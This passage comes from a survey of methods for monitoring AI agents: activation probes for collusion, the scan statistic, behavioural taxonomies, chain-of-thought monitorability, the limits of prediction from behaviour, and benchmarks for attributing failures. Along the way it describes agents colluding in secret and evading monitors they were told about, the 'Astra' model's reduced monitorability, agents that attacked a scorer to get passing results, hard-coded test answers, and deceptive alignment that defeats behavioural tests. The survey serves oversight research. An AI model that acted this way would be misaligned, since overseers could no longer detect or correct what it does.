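Timing can also inflate the results. If a monitor scores an episode after the vote, and only successful collusion counts as positive, every positive case contains votes for the colluders' option. Mohsin and Rahman wrote a rule that flags an episode if anyone voted for that option. It reached an AUROC of 0.990 without using activations, but it catches nothing before the vote. Language models that judged the transcripts had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Monitors should therefore be scored before the outcome, and on failed attempts as well as successful ones.

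Mohsin and Rahman think this problem affects NARCBench's committee scores. That is uncertain because Rose and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about where the committee activations come from. They come from the three rounds of debate according to one passage, and from the final recommendation according to another. For the six other scenario types, the activations come from the final response, which in the code review includes the vote.

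The comparison between probes and text monitors can also mislead. In 57% of committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. To estimate how well a reader of the public record could do, Mohsin and Rahman labelled which option each message supported and trained a classifier on those labels. It caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, against 86% for their probe. The gap between the probe and the text monitors therefore reflects the probe's access to a private instruction more than poor reading by the monitors.

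Their own results contradict their claim that 5% is an upper bound. A classifier based on word counts caught 20% of attempts from the public messages, and a language model judge caught 25%. The messages evidently contain clues besides the option each agent supports, such as tone or choice of words. The total variation distance between honest and collusive records sets the real limit on the share of attempts a text monitor can catch, and that limit must be at least 25%.

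### Free choices and trained goals

To test separately whether activations reveal an agent's decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts that contained the collusion instruction and let each agent choose whether to take part. A probe trained to separate those that joined from those that refused can't rely on the instruction, since all of them received it. The table compares this "decision probe" with the earlier "instruction-level probe".

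| Comparison (AUROC) | Instruction-level probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full prompts | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Joiners and refusers with identical prompts | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents trained to collude and trained to be honest, no instruction | 0.995 | 0.93 |

The 0.98 and the 0.73 are evidence that the activations carry some information about the decision, but the decision probe is not yet a good alarm. Its best version, which Mohsin and Rahman describe as exploratory, caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that coordinated in private. Adding more training examples did not help.

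For the last row of the table, Mohsin and Rahman put the goal into the model's weights. They trained one set of additional weights on colluders' replies, with the instruction removed, and a control set on honest coordinators' replies. They had publicly registered the design and success criterion in advance. In a pilot, agents with the first set voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, and agents with the control set never did.

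The instruction-level probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, although no prompt mentioned collusion. Its AUROC was 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public. The probe therefore does not respond only to the text of an instruction.

Turning this into an alarm was harder. With its threshold set on instructed agents, the probe flagged every run with the collusive weights, but also 21% of runs with the control weights and 28% of runs with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs. The test covered ten scenarios and one set of collusive weights. The probe may also have detected traces of the training replies instead of a goal.

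Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the probes mostly detect an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. Their intervention gives this some support, since erasing the probe's direction from colluders' activations reduced the success rate of collusion from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction did not lower it. Adding the direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. The model seems to use the information in this direction when it colludes, but that information alone is not enough to produce collusion.

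Even so, the probe failed on collusion that arose without any instruction. On episodes released by Shi and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.50, while a classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. Rose and colleagues had found such talk in only 2 of 229 rounds in a similar set-up. They searched the agents' justifications and reflections, so the difference may partly reflect which text each team examined.

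A probe that mainly detects instructions can still be useful if the monitor cannot read the prompts, for instance when an attacker has slipped an instruction into a tool result. Agents may also try to avoid detection. When Mohsin and Rahman told the agents that a monitor was reading their activations, recall fell from 87% to 71%. Recall fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor, though resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Nobody in these experiments trained agents to beat the probe, which would be a harder test.

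### Finding the colluders

Once an alarm goes off, an operator needs to know which agents to investigate. Mohsin and Rahman adapted a scan statistic, a method for finding an unusual subset among many units. For each possible group C, it compares the average score inside the group with the average outside, and adjusts for the group's size:

S(C) = (mean score in C − mean score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/(n − |C|))

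For the five scores in the earlier example, S is 1.77 for the second agent alone, 2.61 for the second and fourth together, and 2.04 for the first, second and fourth together. The scan therefore identifies the right pair without needing the number of colluders in advance. The best group of any given size always consists of the agents with the highest scores, so the program does not have to try every subset.

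With the instruction-level probe, the scan identified the exact set of colluders almost every time. Much of that success comes from detecting which agents had received the instruction. Combining scores did not help with raising the alarm, because one score is enough when every colluder stands out individually. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the highest single score caught 86% of attempts, a generalised likelihood ratio caught 85%, and the scan caught 76%.

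### Access to every agent

These methods all require the activations of every agent in the group. A company can record activations only for models it runs itself, and a provider of closed models can record them only for the agents it hosts. If a travel company's agent negotiates with a hotel chain's agent, and the two run on models from different providers, there may be no single party with both sets of activations.

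Three of the five NARCBench methods need only one number per agent, so the parties could in principle exchange scores without sharing activations. They would first have to put scores from different models on a common scale. The NARCBench experiments did not test this, because all the agents in a group used the same model. Alignment would not work in a group of different models, because it compares activation vectors directly and the vectors of two different models do not correspond. Sharing scores also assumes that every party reports them honestly, including a party whose own agents are colluding.

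## Behavioural interpretability: what can be inferred from actions

A monitor that cannot read an agent's activations often has only a record of what the agent did. Behavioural interpretability explains a system from such a record. The main difficulty is that the record covers only situations the agent has already met, while monitoring usually requires predicting what the agent will do next.

### Explanations, scores and logs

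Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, a paper that calls for behavioural tests of AI agents, describe the aim formally. Let π be an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and let M(π) be its score on a performance test. Let φ(π) be the property an analyst cares about, such as the agent's strategy or its robustness. The score fails to identify the property if two policies exist for which

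M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B)

A behavioural test adds a quantity B(π), computed from the agent's trajectories, such that

φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B) ⇒ B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B)

For example, two coding agents are asked to fix a bug, and both of their programs pass every test. One agent hard-coded the expected answers for the failing cases, and the other repaired the algorithm. Their scores are equal, but the size and structure of their edits would distinguish them.

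A performance test goes no further than M. Logging supplies the trajectories but doesn't explain them. For example, the six-step record of the trip lists only what each agent did. A model's account of itself is another log entry, which an analyst has to check against the rest.

The second condition is hard to meet because B must separate every pair of policies that differ in φ, but trajectories show an agent's behaviour only in the situations that arose. If φ concerns other situations, there may be no B that meets this condition.

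Biologists have long studied animals by observing their behaviour. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen proposed asking how, why and when a behaviour arises, and in what lineage. In *Nature*, Rahwan and colleagues (2019) called for a similar study of AI systems, which they named "machine behaviour". *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites that article and argues that agents are now complex enough to need this kind of description alongside the study of their internals.

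### A vocabulary for what agents do

Ethologists often start with a list of named behaviours, such as grooming or nest building. Gao and colleagues built an equivalent for agents, called Act-ONOMY, because each earlier study of traces had invented its own categories. It has three levels, with 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 leaf categories. The ten actions are:

- grounding (exchanges with users, environments, tools and other agents) and retrieval;
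- reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding and executing;
- reflecting (reviewing its own work), learning (changes that last beyond one episode) and memory (storing, updating and deleting notes).

The categories come from published descriptions of agents, not from traces. A language model extracted 780 sentences about agent behaviour from 35 conference papers. The researchers set seven papers aside for testing and dropped eight as off topic, which left 565 sentences from 20 papers. They took their first categories from CoALA, a framework for language agents. For each sentence, a language model suggested an existing category or a new one, and a researcher accepted, renamed, replaced or rejected the suggestion. When they applied the finished list to the seven test papers, they needed no new top-level action.

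Gao and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this method, which is that papers often describe what an agent is designed to do rather than what it does. The statement that an agent "reflects" may mean only that its prompt tells it to. The list may also lack categories for low-level behaviour that shows up only in traces.

A program applies the categories to a trace in six steps:

1. It splits the trace into turns, each with an observation, a written thought and an action.
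2. It marks the passages in the thought and the action that indicate a behaviour.
3. It labels each passage with an action, a sub-action and a leaf category, or proposes a new category if none fits.
4. It consults a library of ambiguous passages that people have already settled.
5. It counts the labels, divides the run into phases and summarises each phase.
6. It assembles a profile in which every label is linked to the passage behind it.

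### The trip, coded by hand

The trip record is short enough to code without the program. It contains no written thoughts, so only the actions get labels.

| Step | What the agent did | Action | Sub-action | Leaf category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner sends the requirements | Grounding | Interact with other agents | Dispatch task to sub-agent |
| 2 | Researcher searches for flights | Retrieval | Retrieve from open web | Retrieve from open web |
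| 3 | Researcher saves the flight note | Memory | Store information | Store information in working memory |
| 4 | Researcher searches for hotels | Retrieval | Retrieve from open web | Retrieve from open web |
| 4 | Researcher picks the cheapest | Reasoning | Comparing and ranking | Rank items by criteria |
| 4 | Researcher saves the hotel note | Memory | Store information | Store information in working memory |
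| 5 | Verifier compares notes with request | Evaluating | Evaluating with goals, requirements or constraints | Requirement-satisfaction check |
| 6 | Planner pays | Executing | Executing plan | Execute strategy |

Some of these choices are debatable. Another coder could label the payment as grounding, because it is a command to an outside system, or label the verifier's approval separately as a decision.

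The coding does not reveal the error, because the labels record what kind of action an agent took, not whether it was correct. Every label would be the same if the researcher had included the arrival date in its note. The labels do show that no agent returned to the search results between the note and the payment. This weakness in how the team works would also be present on trips that went well.

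### How reliable is the coding?

Gao and colleagues measured agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Two people coded 90 passages from traces and chose the same top-level action for 86% of them. The agreement expected by chance was about 24%, so κ is 0.81.

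| Level | Two people | A person and a model | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.81 | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Sub-action | 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Leaf category | 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.65 |

The ten actions are fairly dependable, but the leaf categories are not. The two people chose the same leaf for only 30% of passages. Some of these disagreements may be minor, since many of the 120 leaves have similar meanings.

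The three models agreed with one another on leaves far more than they agreed with people. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests the models share tendencies that people do not. Consistent labels from several models are therefore weak evidence that the labels are right. The models' agreement figures also cover only passages that all three picked out, so they omit disagreement about whether a passage showed a behaviour at all.

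### What the profiles showed

The first case study compares 100 runs from each of three systems. AG2 worked on mathematical word problems, while HyperAgent and SWE-agent tried to fix reported software bugs. Reasoning made up 24.0% of HyperAgent's labels and 15.7% of SWE-agent's, while executing made up 17.3% and 29.5% respectively.

None of the bugs in the 100 HyperAgent runs appears on the list of those the system solved, so its numbers describe only failed runs. Failed runs may contain more reasoning, which could explain the difference between the two coding systems without any difference in character. In a second case study, Gao and colleagues compared two SWE-agent runs, and reasoning made up 22 of 53 labels in the failed run and 9 of 33 in the successful one.

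The profiles were stable, however. Gao and colleagues measured the distance between profiles, where 0 means identical. Different samples of 25 runs from the same system were typically 0.06 to 0.07 apart, while different systems were 0.15 to 0.24 apart. An operator could compare profiles to notice that an agent's behaviour has changed after an update, but not to learn why.

In the failed SWE-agent run, the agent wrote that it would be prudent to test its change, noted that it could not run the necessary server, and submitted the change anyway. A pass-or-fail score would not distinguish this from an honest attempt that the agent had tested as well as it could.

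Gao and colleagues coded 16 failed and 16 successful runs to see whether the pattern recurs. They found it in four of the failed runs and one of the successful ones. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time (Fisher's exact test), and the pattern depends on leaf categories, the least reliable level of the coding. Reflection in the last three turns distinguished the groups more clearly. It made up 9.5% of labels in failed runs and 2.8% in successful ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points. But reflection's share over whole runs was about the same in both groups, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory.

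### Inferring a strategy

Counting labels discards their order. Cherep and colleagues want researchers to use the whole sequence of actions to infer the agent's policy, including its implicit objectives, constraints and rules of thumb.

Suppose a travel site shows five flights, one per page, and the third is both the cheapest and the first to meet the traveller's requirements. One agent opens the first three pages and books the third flight. Another opens all five and goes back to the third. Both book the same flight, but the first agent satisfices (it takes the first acceptable option) and the second maximises (it looks for the best one). If the fifth flight were the cheapest instead, the first agent would still book the third, and the traveller would pay more.

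This inference works only because the site shows the agents one flight at a time. If the search tool returned all five at once, the comparison would take place inside the model, and both traces would show one search and one booking. What an analyst can infer from actions therefore depends partly on how the tools divide the work into steps.

Cherep and colleagues found strategies of this kind in their earlier experiments. The agents often relied on brittle rules of thumb, and the resulting flaws did not always show in their payoffs. *Position* reports no new experiments. Cherep and colleagues concede that people read trajectories slowly and subjectively, and that the automated methods they hope for may not yet be reliable.

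### Written reasoning

Some of what Act-ONOMY's program labels is the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which can be very informative. In the failed SWE-agent run, the actions alone would show an edit followed by a submission. The reasoning trace also shows that the agent knew it should test the change and could not.

Still, these self-reports can be unfaithful. Cherep and colleagues cite work by Matton and colleagues (2025) in which even plausible explanations may not have reflected a model's actual reasoning. A profile built from both thoughts and actions mixes what an agent did with how it described itself. An analyst can separate the two by labelling the actions first, then checking whether the thoughts fit.

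A monitor can work even if an agent's reasoning is not completely faithful, as long as the reasoning reveals misbehavior when it occurs. OpenAI calls this property monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's definition: the extent to which a model's chain of thought "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior".

By this standard, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were easy to monitor, since many wrote openly about what they were doing. One of the two models behind them was GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was less monitorable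 than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

OpenAI tested Astra both with its reasoning left alone and with direct encouragement to evade monitoring. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI concludes, largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, that models of this class could evade its monitors of written reasoning under adversarial conditions. It found no sign of reasoning concealed in ordinary, unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

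In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra also broke security and safety rules less often than its predecessor. This is reassuring only if the evaluators identified violations from the model's actions. If they relied partly on its written reasoning, a less monitorable model could appear to commit fewer violations because the evaluators missed more of them.

Future models may be even harder to monitor. Astra uses looped Transformers, in which activations pass through the same layers several times, so the model can do more computation without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies may take the technique further until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.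 Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee agents.

A monitor that reads both reasoning and actions loses some evidence when the reasoning becomes less revealing, but it still has the evidence from actions. For example, an agent that breaks into another company's systems still has to send requests to them. The monitor's best possible recall, limited by β ≤ α + d, then depends more on how much good and bad agents differ in their actions alone.

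### Two agents with the same record

Even a complete and accurate record of an agent's actions may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much can be predicted from such a record.

Suppose an agent acts on a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and chooses the decision it expects to give the best outcome. The agent is "grounded" if it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in its training environment. An observer knows how often each outcome follows each decision in that environment, but cannot see the world model.

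In the main example, a medical agent chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and a patient either recovers (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0). Recovery also depends on blood pressure, Z. The agent then moves to patients who take a second drug, which the agent knows fixes Z at a particular level z. The problem is to predict which treatment it will choose for these patients.

Let Δ be the recovery rate that the agent expects from treatment 1 minus the rate it expects from treatment 0, once the drug has fixed Z at z. The lowest value consistent with the record is

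min Δ = P₁(Z = z, Y = 1) + P₀(Z = z, Y = 0) − 1

where P₁ and P₀ are the observed probabilities under treatments 1 and 0. If the result is above zero, the observer can be sure that the agent will not choose treatment 0.

For patients whose blood pressure was already at z, the drug changes nothing, so a grounded agent must expect the outcomes the observer has seen. The agent could believe anything about the other patients. In the worst case for treatment 1, the agent believes that none of them would recover with treatment 1 and all of them would recover with treatment 0. The expected recovery rate is then P₁(Z = z, Y = 1) for treatment 1 and 1 − P₀(Z = z, Y = 0) for treatment 0. Subtracting the second from the first gives the bound.

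Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the same record. In the table, agent A has one and agent B has the other. There are five equally common types of patient, which the observer cannot tell apart.

| Type | Blood pressure already at z? | Recovers without the drug | With the drug, according to A | With the drug, according to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | With treatment 1 | With treatment 1 | With treatment 1 |
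| 2 | No | With treatment 1 | With neither | With treatment 0 |
| 3 | No | With treatment 0 | With treatment 1 | With treatment 0 |
| 4 | Yes | With either | With either | With either |
| 5 | No | With neither | With treatment 1 | With treatment 0 |
| Recovery rate, treatment 1 | | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Recovery rate, treatment 0 | | 40% | 20% | 80% |

Without the drug, both agents correctly expect treatment 1 to cure 60% of patients and treatment 0 to cure 40%. Both therefore prefer treatment 1, and no record of their decisions would distinguish them. With the drug, A still prefers treatment 1, while B switches to treatment 0. The bound is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, which equals the difference B expects.

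More data of the same kind would not help. If the treatments do not affect blood pressure, the bound can exceed zero only when more than half of the observed patients already had blood pressure at z. Here only 40% did, so the observer could not have ruled out treatment 0, whatever those patients' outcomes were.

These results assume a competent agent that pursues the outcome the observer measures, and the observer learns less under weaker assumptions. If the agent's beliefs may differ from the observed probabilities by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, the bound falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the agent pursues a private notion of health that is met in at least 90% of recoveries, the bound is −0.64. If the agent knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, the bound is −1, so the observer can rule out nothing from its past behaviour.

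An observer cannot fully determine some of an agent's beliefs even in familiar surroundings. One example is the agent's belief about the share of patients who would recover with treatment 0 but not with treatment 1, which is one way to define the harm done by treatment 1. From the recovery rates of 40% and 60%, an observer can conclude only that the agent puts this share between 0% and 40%. Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. An observer can never tell from an agent's behaviour whether it thinks a patient's outcome would have been different had the patient belonged to another group, because a belief in no difference fits every possible record.

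The bounds describe the worst case, so they limit what an observer can prove from an agent's behaviour, not how well someone can predict what it will do. Agent B's world model is rather contrived, and a doctor who knew how the second drug works might have good reason to dismiss it. Bellot and colleagues show that such causal assumptions tighten the bounds. They did not test language-model agents, which may not maximise any one outcome consistently.

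### Can anyone tell what an agent wants?

People often explain behaviour by naming a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can objectively measure whether an agent has a goal. They focus on a measure by MacDermott and colleagues (2024), which treats an agent as directed towards an outcome to the extent that its actions can be predicted by assuming it is optimising that outcome. A mouse that keeps moving towards cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low.

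Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections are technical. For example, if the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so wandering looks optimal. They accept that such cases are easy to fix. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure gives a score of zero when an agent cannot affect the outcome, and Everitt and colleagues (2025) first estimate what an agent can do and then ask how far it uses that ability.

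Determining how specific the goal is poses a harder problem. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food. It may want to eat the cheese now or to keep it from another mouse. Adding a condition makes any description of the goal more specific, and the observed path may fit all of these descriptions equally well.

The measure also treats the agent as acting alone. Suppose two mice are in the maze, and one sees the other move away from the cheese. The mouse that moved away may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To interpret either mouse's behaviour, an analyst has to consider what each believes about the other's beliefs. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

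Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent does not remove these difficulties. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. A goal may also lie partly outside the agent, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. As evidence, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

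That experiment is weak evidence about goals. A network's weights determine everything it computes, so they contained the information about its task, and running each network on a few examples might have revealed that task. The classifiers failed to extract the information from the raw weights. Mohsin and Rahman's probe, which read activations instead of weights, almost perfectly separated agents trained to collude from agents trained to coordinate honestly. That result counts against the claim that probes cannot detect trained aims at all.

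Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the reply that measures of goals are useful approximations, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions hold. This position seems right for monitoring. A monitor needs to distinguish between descriptions of a goal that predict different actions in situations that matter, but it rarely needs the one correct description.

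For example, the July agents' attack makes sense whether they wanted to understand the test's scorer or wanted passing scores. If OpenAI had published the scorer's code, agents that only wanted to understand it would have had no further reason to attack, but agents that wanted passing scores might have looked for another way to get them. Granularity therefore raises the same problem as the two medical agents, since several explanations fit the record but imply different behaviour in other situations.

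Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to study agents in realistic simulations and observe traits such as persistence without first deciding what the agents want. They acknowledge that the way people use agents keeps changing, so a simulation that is realistic today may not be in a few years.

### What experiments add

An analyst who can change an agent's surroundings can distinguish between explanations that fit observational records equally well. Cherep and colleagues built a program that intercepts web pages before they reach a shopping agent and alters one feature, such as a product's price or rating. In ordinary records, highly rated products may also be cheap, so an analyst cannot tell which feature the agent responds to. When only the rating differs between two versions of a page, a consistent change in the agent's choices must come from the rating. In these tests, agents were far more sensitive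 than people to every feature the experimenters changed.

Experiments can also reveal differences between systems with similar scores. Cherep and colleagues cite a study by Raffin and colleagues (2023) that compared learned walking controllers for robots with simple oscillators that ignore the robot's sensors. The oscillators were competitive on standard benchmarks. When the sensor readings became noisy, the learned controllers performed much worse, while the oscillators kept working.

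The same holds for the medical agents. An observer who gives each of them a few simulated patients on the second drug will see A choose treatment 1 and B choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove more generally that the bounds become tighter when agents are also grounded in experimental environments, where someone has fixed some of the relevant variables. This is true even if no experiment fully reproduces the new setting. With the two mice, an experimenter can script the movements of one and watch how the other responds, so the analyst no longer has to work out what each believes about the other.

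The observer could also ask A and B what they expect the second drug to do. That would take less effort than an experiment, but it would again rely on self-reports.

An experiment works only if someone thinks of the right condition to test and the agent behaves as it would in ordinary use. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model acts as its trainers want while pursuing a different aim. Suppose such an agent can tell when it is being watched. Let Z be whether anyone is watching, and z the case where nobody is. Then P(Z = z) is zero in every record an observer can collect, and the bound is −1, so even a long history of good behaviour proves nothing about what the agent does unobserved. A test can help only if the agent cannot distinguish it from ordinary work.

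## Finding which agent and which step caused a failure

After a team of agents fails, its operator has to decide what to repair. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and step responsible for the failure. This is hard even though the analyst, unlike someone predicting what an agent will do next, already knows the outcome. Researchers disagree about what makes a step responsible, and even the best methods pick the wrong step in about half or more of natural failures.

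### Three definitions of the decisive step

Suppose the traveller also wants a hotel with free cancellation, and this time the researcher invents a fact:

| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Sends the researcher the request |
| 2 | Researcher | Searches for hotels in the wrong month |
| 3 | Researcher | Notices, repeats the search with the right dates and finds a hotel whose listing gives no cancellation terms |
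| 4 | Researcher | Reports that the hotel offers free cancellation |
| 5 | Verifier | Approves the hotel, although its job is to check such claims |
| 6 | Planner | Pays a rate that turns out to be non-refundable |

The mistake at step 2 did no harm, because the researcher corrected it at step 3. An analyst who looks for the first visible mistake will still blame step 2.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for a step whose correction would have changed the outcome. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results if the agent takes a correct action at step t and the later steps adjust to it. Step t is then a decisive error if

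Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

Either an honest report at step 4 or a proper check at step 5 would have saved the booking. When fixing any one of several steps would have prevented a failure, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest, which here is the researcher's report at step 4.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable:

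t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

After step 4, the verifier could still have caught the invented claim. An analyst would blame the verifier at step 5, since it was responsible for catching such errors. The formula alone does not give this answer, because the planner could still have looked up the hotel's terms before paying, so failure became strictly inevitable only at step 6. To blame the verifier, the analyst also needs a rule about which agent was supposed to catch which mistakes.

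The choice affects repairs, because an operator who blames step 4 will try to stop the researcher from inventing facts, while one who blames step 5 will improve the checking. Other definitions cover more than one step. *DCFA* (2026) contrasts the decisive error with two alternatives in earlier work: locating the mistakes that set off a cascade, and listing every error in a run. In *ASCon* (2026), the correct answer is a set of faulty agents, each with its faulty steps and types of failure. A method may score well under one definition and badly under another.

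### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems on questions that require web research and other tools. Of these runs, 126 come from systems generated by a program called CaptainAgent and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

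Three experts spent about 84 hours choosing one agent and one step as the cause of failure in each run. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their choices and settled those by discussion. They did not correct the chosen steps and rerun the tasks, so the labels are their opinions about what would have happened.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the records to GPT-4o in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole record and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. In binary search, it repeatedly decides which half of the remaining record contains the mistake. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

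| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The models were clearly better than chance at naming the agent, but hardly better at naming the step. On Magentic-One runs of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero with all three methods. However, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the label in 43% of Magentic-One runs, which could still save an engineer some reading.

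### TraceElephant

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not exactly what it had read. For the generated systems, it includes the agents' instructions and tools, but not which messages an agent could see at a given step or what the software added to its prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues reviewed the 184 cases and estimate that a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone in at least 21% of them, or about 39. In the hotel example, an analyst who sees only the outputs cannot tell whether the researcher invented the cancellation terms or copied them from a false listing.

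TraceElephant was built to measure the difference complete records make. A program between the agents and their language model copied every request and reply, along with any tool calls it could observe. Of the 380 runs collected, 220 failed: 85 by CaptainAgent's teams, 91 by Magentic-One and 44 by SWE-agent, a single coding agent whose modules are treated as separate components. Each record also includes the system's configuration and code.

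Three experienced developers labelled the failures. Before discussing their answers, they had an agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. They agreed far more than chance would explain but still differed on a good number of steps. They later reached unanimous labels through discussion, though some failures may have more than one reasonable answer.

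The main test used an agent built on GPT-4o that could look up the input and output of any step. It also had the correct answer to the task, or the test results for coding tasks. The experimenters removed parts of the same records and measured the share of correct attributions:

| Record | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Without the task description and system details | 0.57 | 0.23 |
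| Without the inputs to each step | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Outputs only | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Chen, Wang and colleagues report that complete records improve step accuracy by 76%. This is a relative gain. Accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.30, which is 13 percentage points, or about 29 more correct steps in 220 runs. They also conclude that missing information affects step accuracy more than agent accuracy, because the relative gain for agent accuracy is only 22%. In percentage points, the two gains are almost equal, at 13 for steps and 12 for agents.

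The comparison is still good evidence that inputs matter, since the runs, the labels and the model stayed the same. However, even with a complete record and the correct answer, the method missed the labelled step in 70% of runs.

### Re-running the system

An analyst who can run the system again can test a suspected cause. Chen, Wang and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. The attribution agent proposes up to three suspect steps and states what each should have produced.
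2. The software replays the run up to a suspect step.
3. It changes that step's input to steer the agent away from the mistake.
4. The attribution agent checks whether the next three steps go as expected or the old problem returns.

This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of about seven runs in 220. Agent accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%.

The small gain is weak evidence of what re-running could achieve, because the experimenters stopped each replay after three steps. They found that many tasks would fail anyway because of flaws in the system's design, and that longer replays added random variation. But a three-step replay tests only whether a correction improves the next few steps, not whether it would have made the run succeed or whether failure had become inevitable.

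A full test has to allow for chance, because an agent may act differently each time it runs. One measure of a step's effect is

E_t = P(success | step t corrected) − P(success | step t unchanged)

The analyst estimates both probabilities by continuing the run many times from each version of the step. Suppose the verifier catches invented facts 30% of the time, so the hotel booking succeeds in 30% of runs that continue from the false report and in 60% of those that continue from the true one. A single success after the correction would prove little. The analyst would need about 42 continuations of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. This takes a lot of computation for a long run with several suspect steps, and it requires a simulated booking site to avoid making real bookings.

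### Several defensible causes

A more basic objection is that a failure may not have one correct explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark built from 289 runs by CaptainAgent's teams and Magentic-One. Three hired experts independently marked every step they thought had helped cause a failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. The benchmark keeps all their answers.

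Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These shares mean that the chance of a second expert agreeing with any given mark was about 48%. Some disagreements were about strategy. For example, one expert may expect the team to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

Step accuracy is hard to interpret when experts can disagree about which step caused a failure. If a benchmark keeps one label per run, a method gets no credit for naming another step that an expert would defend. When a method scores 30%, the other 70% includes both real mistakes and differences of opinion, in unknown proportions. A method can also raise its score by learning which of several causes the labellers tend to choose.

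In and colleagues propose to score a ranking of steps instead. They run a model several times, rank the steps by how often it marks them, and compare this with the experts' ranking. Let rᵢ be the number of experts who marked the step in position i of the model's ranking. In its simpler version, the score is

nDCG = [ Σ rᵢ / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ the same sum for the best possible order ]

Suppose all three experts mark the researcher's false report, two mark the verifier's approval and one marks the payment. A model that ranks the approval first, ranks the report second and omits the payment scores 3.89/4.76, or 0.82. If the benchmark kept only the false report as its label, the model's first choice would count as wrong.

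Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.44 on Magentic-One and 0.79 on the generated systems with a version of this score that gives extra weight to steps several experts marked. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. In and colleagues changed the models, the runs and the score together, so their results do not establish their conclusion that earlier studies found models weak at attribution because of how the benchmarks were designed. They would have to score the same answers with both the earlier score and the new one to separate the effect of scoring from the other changes.

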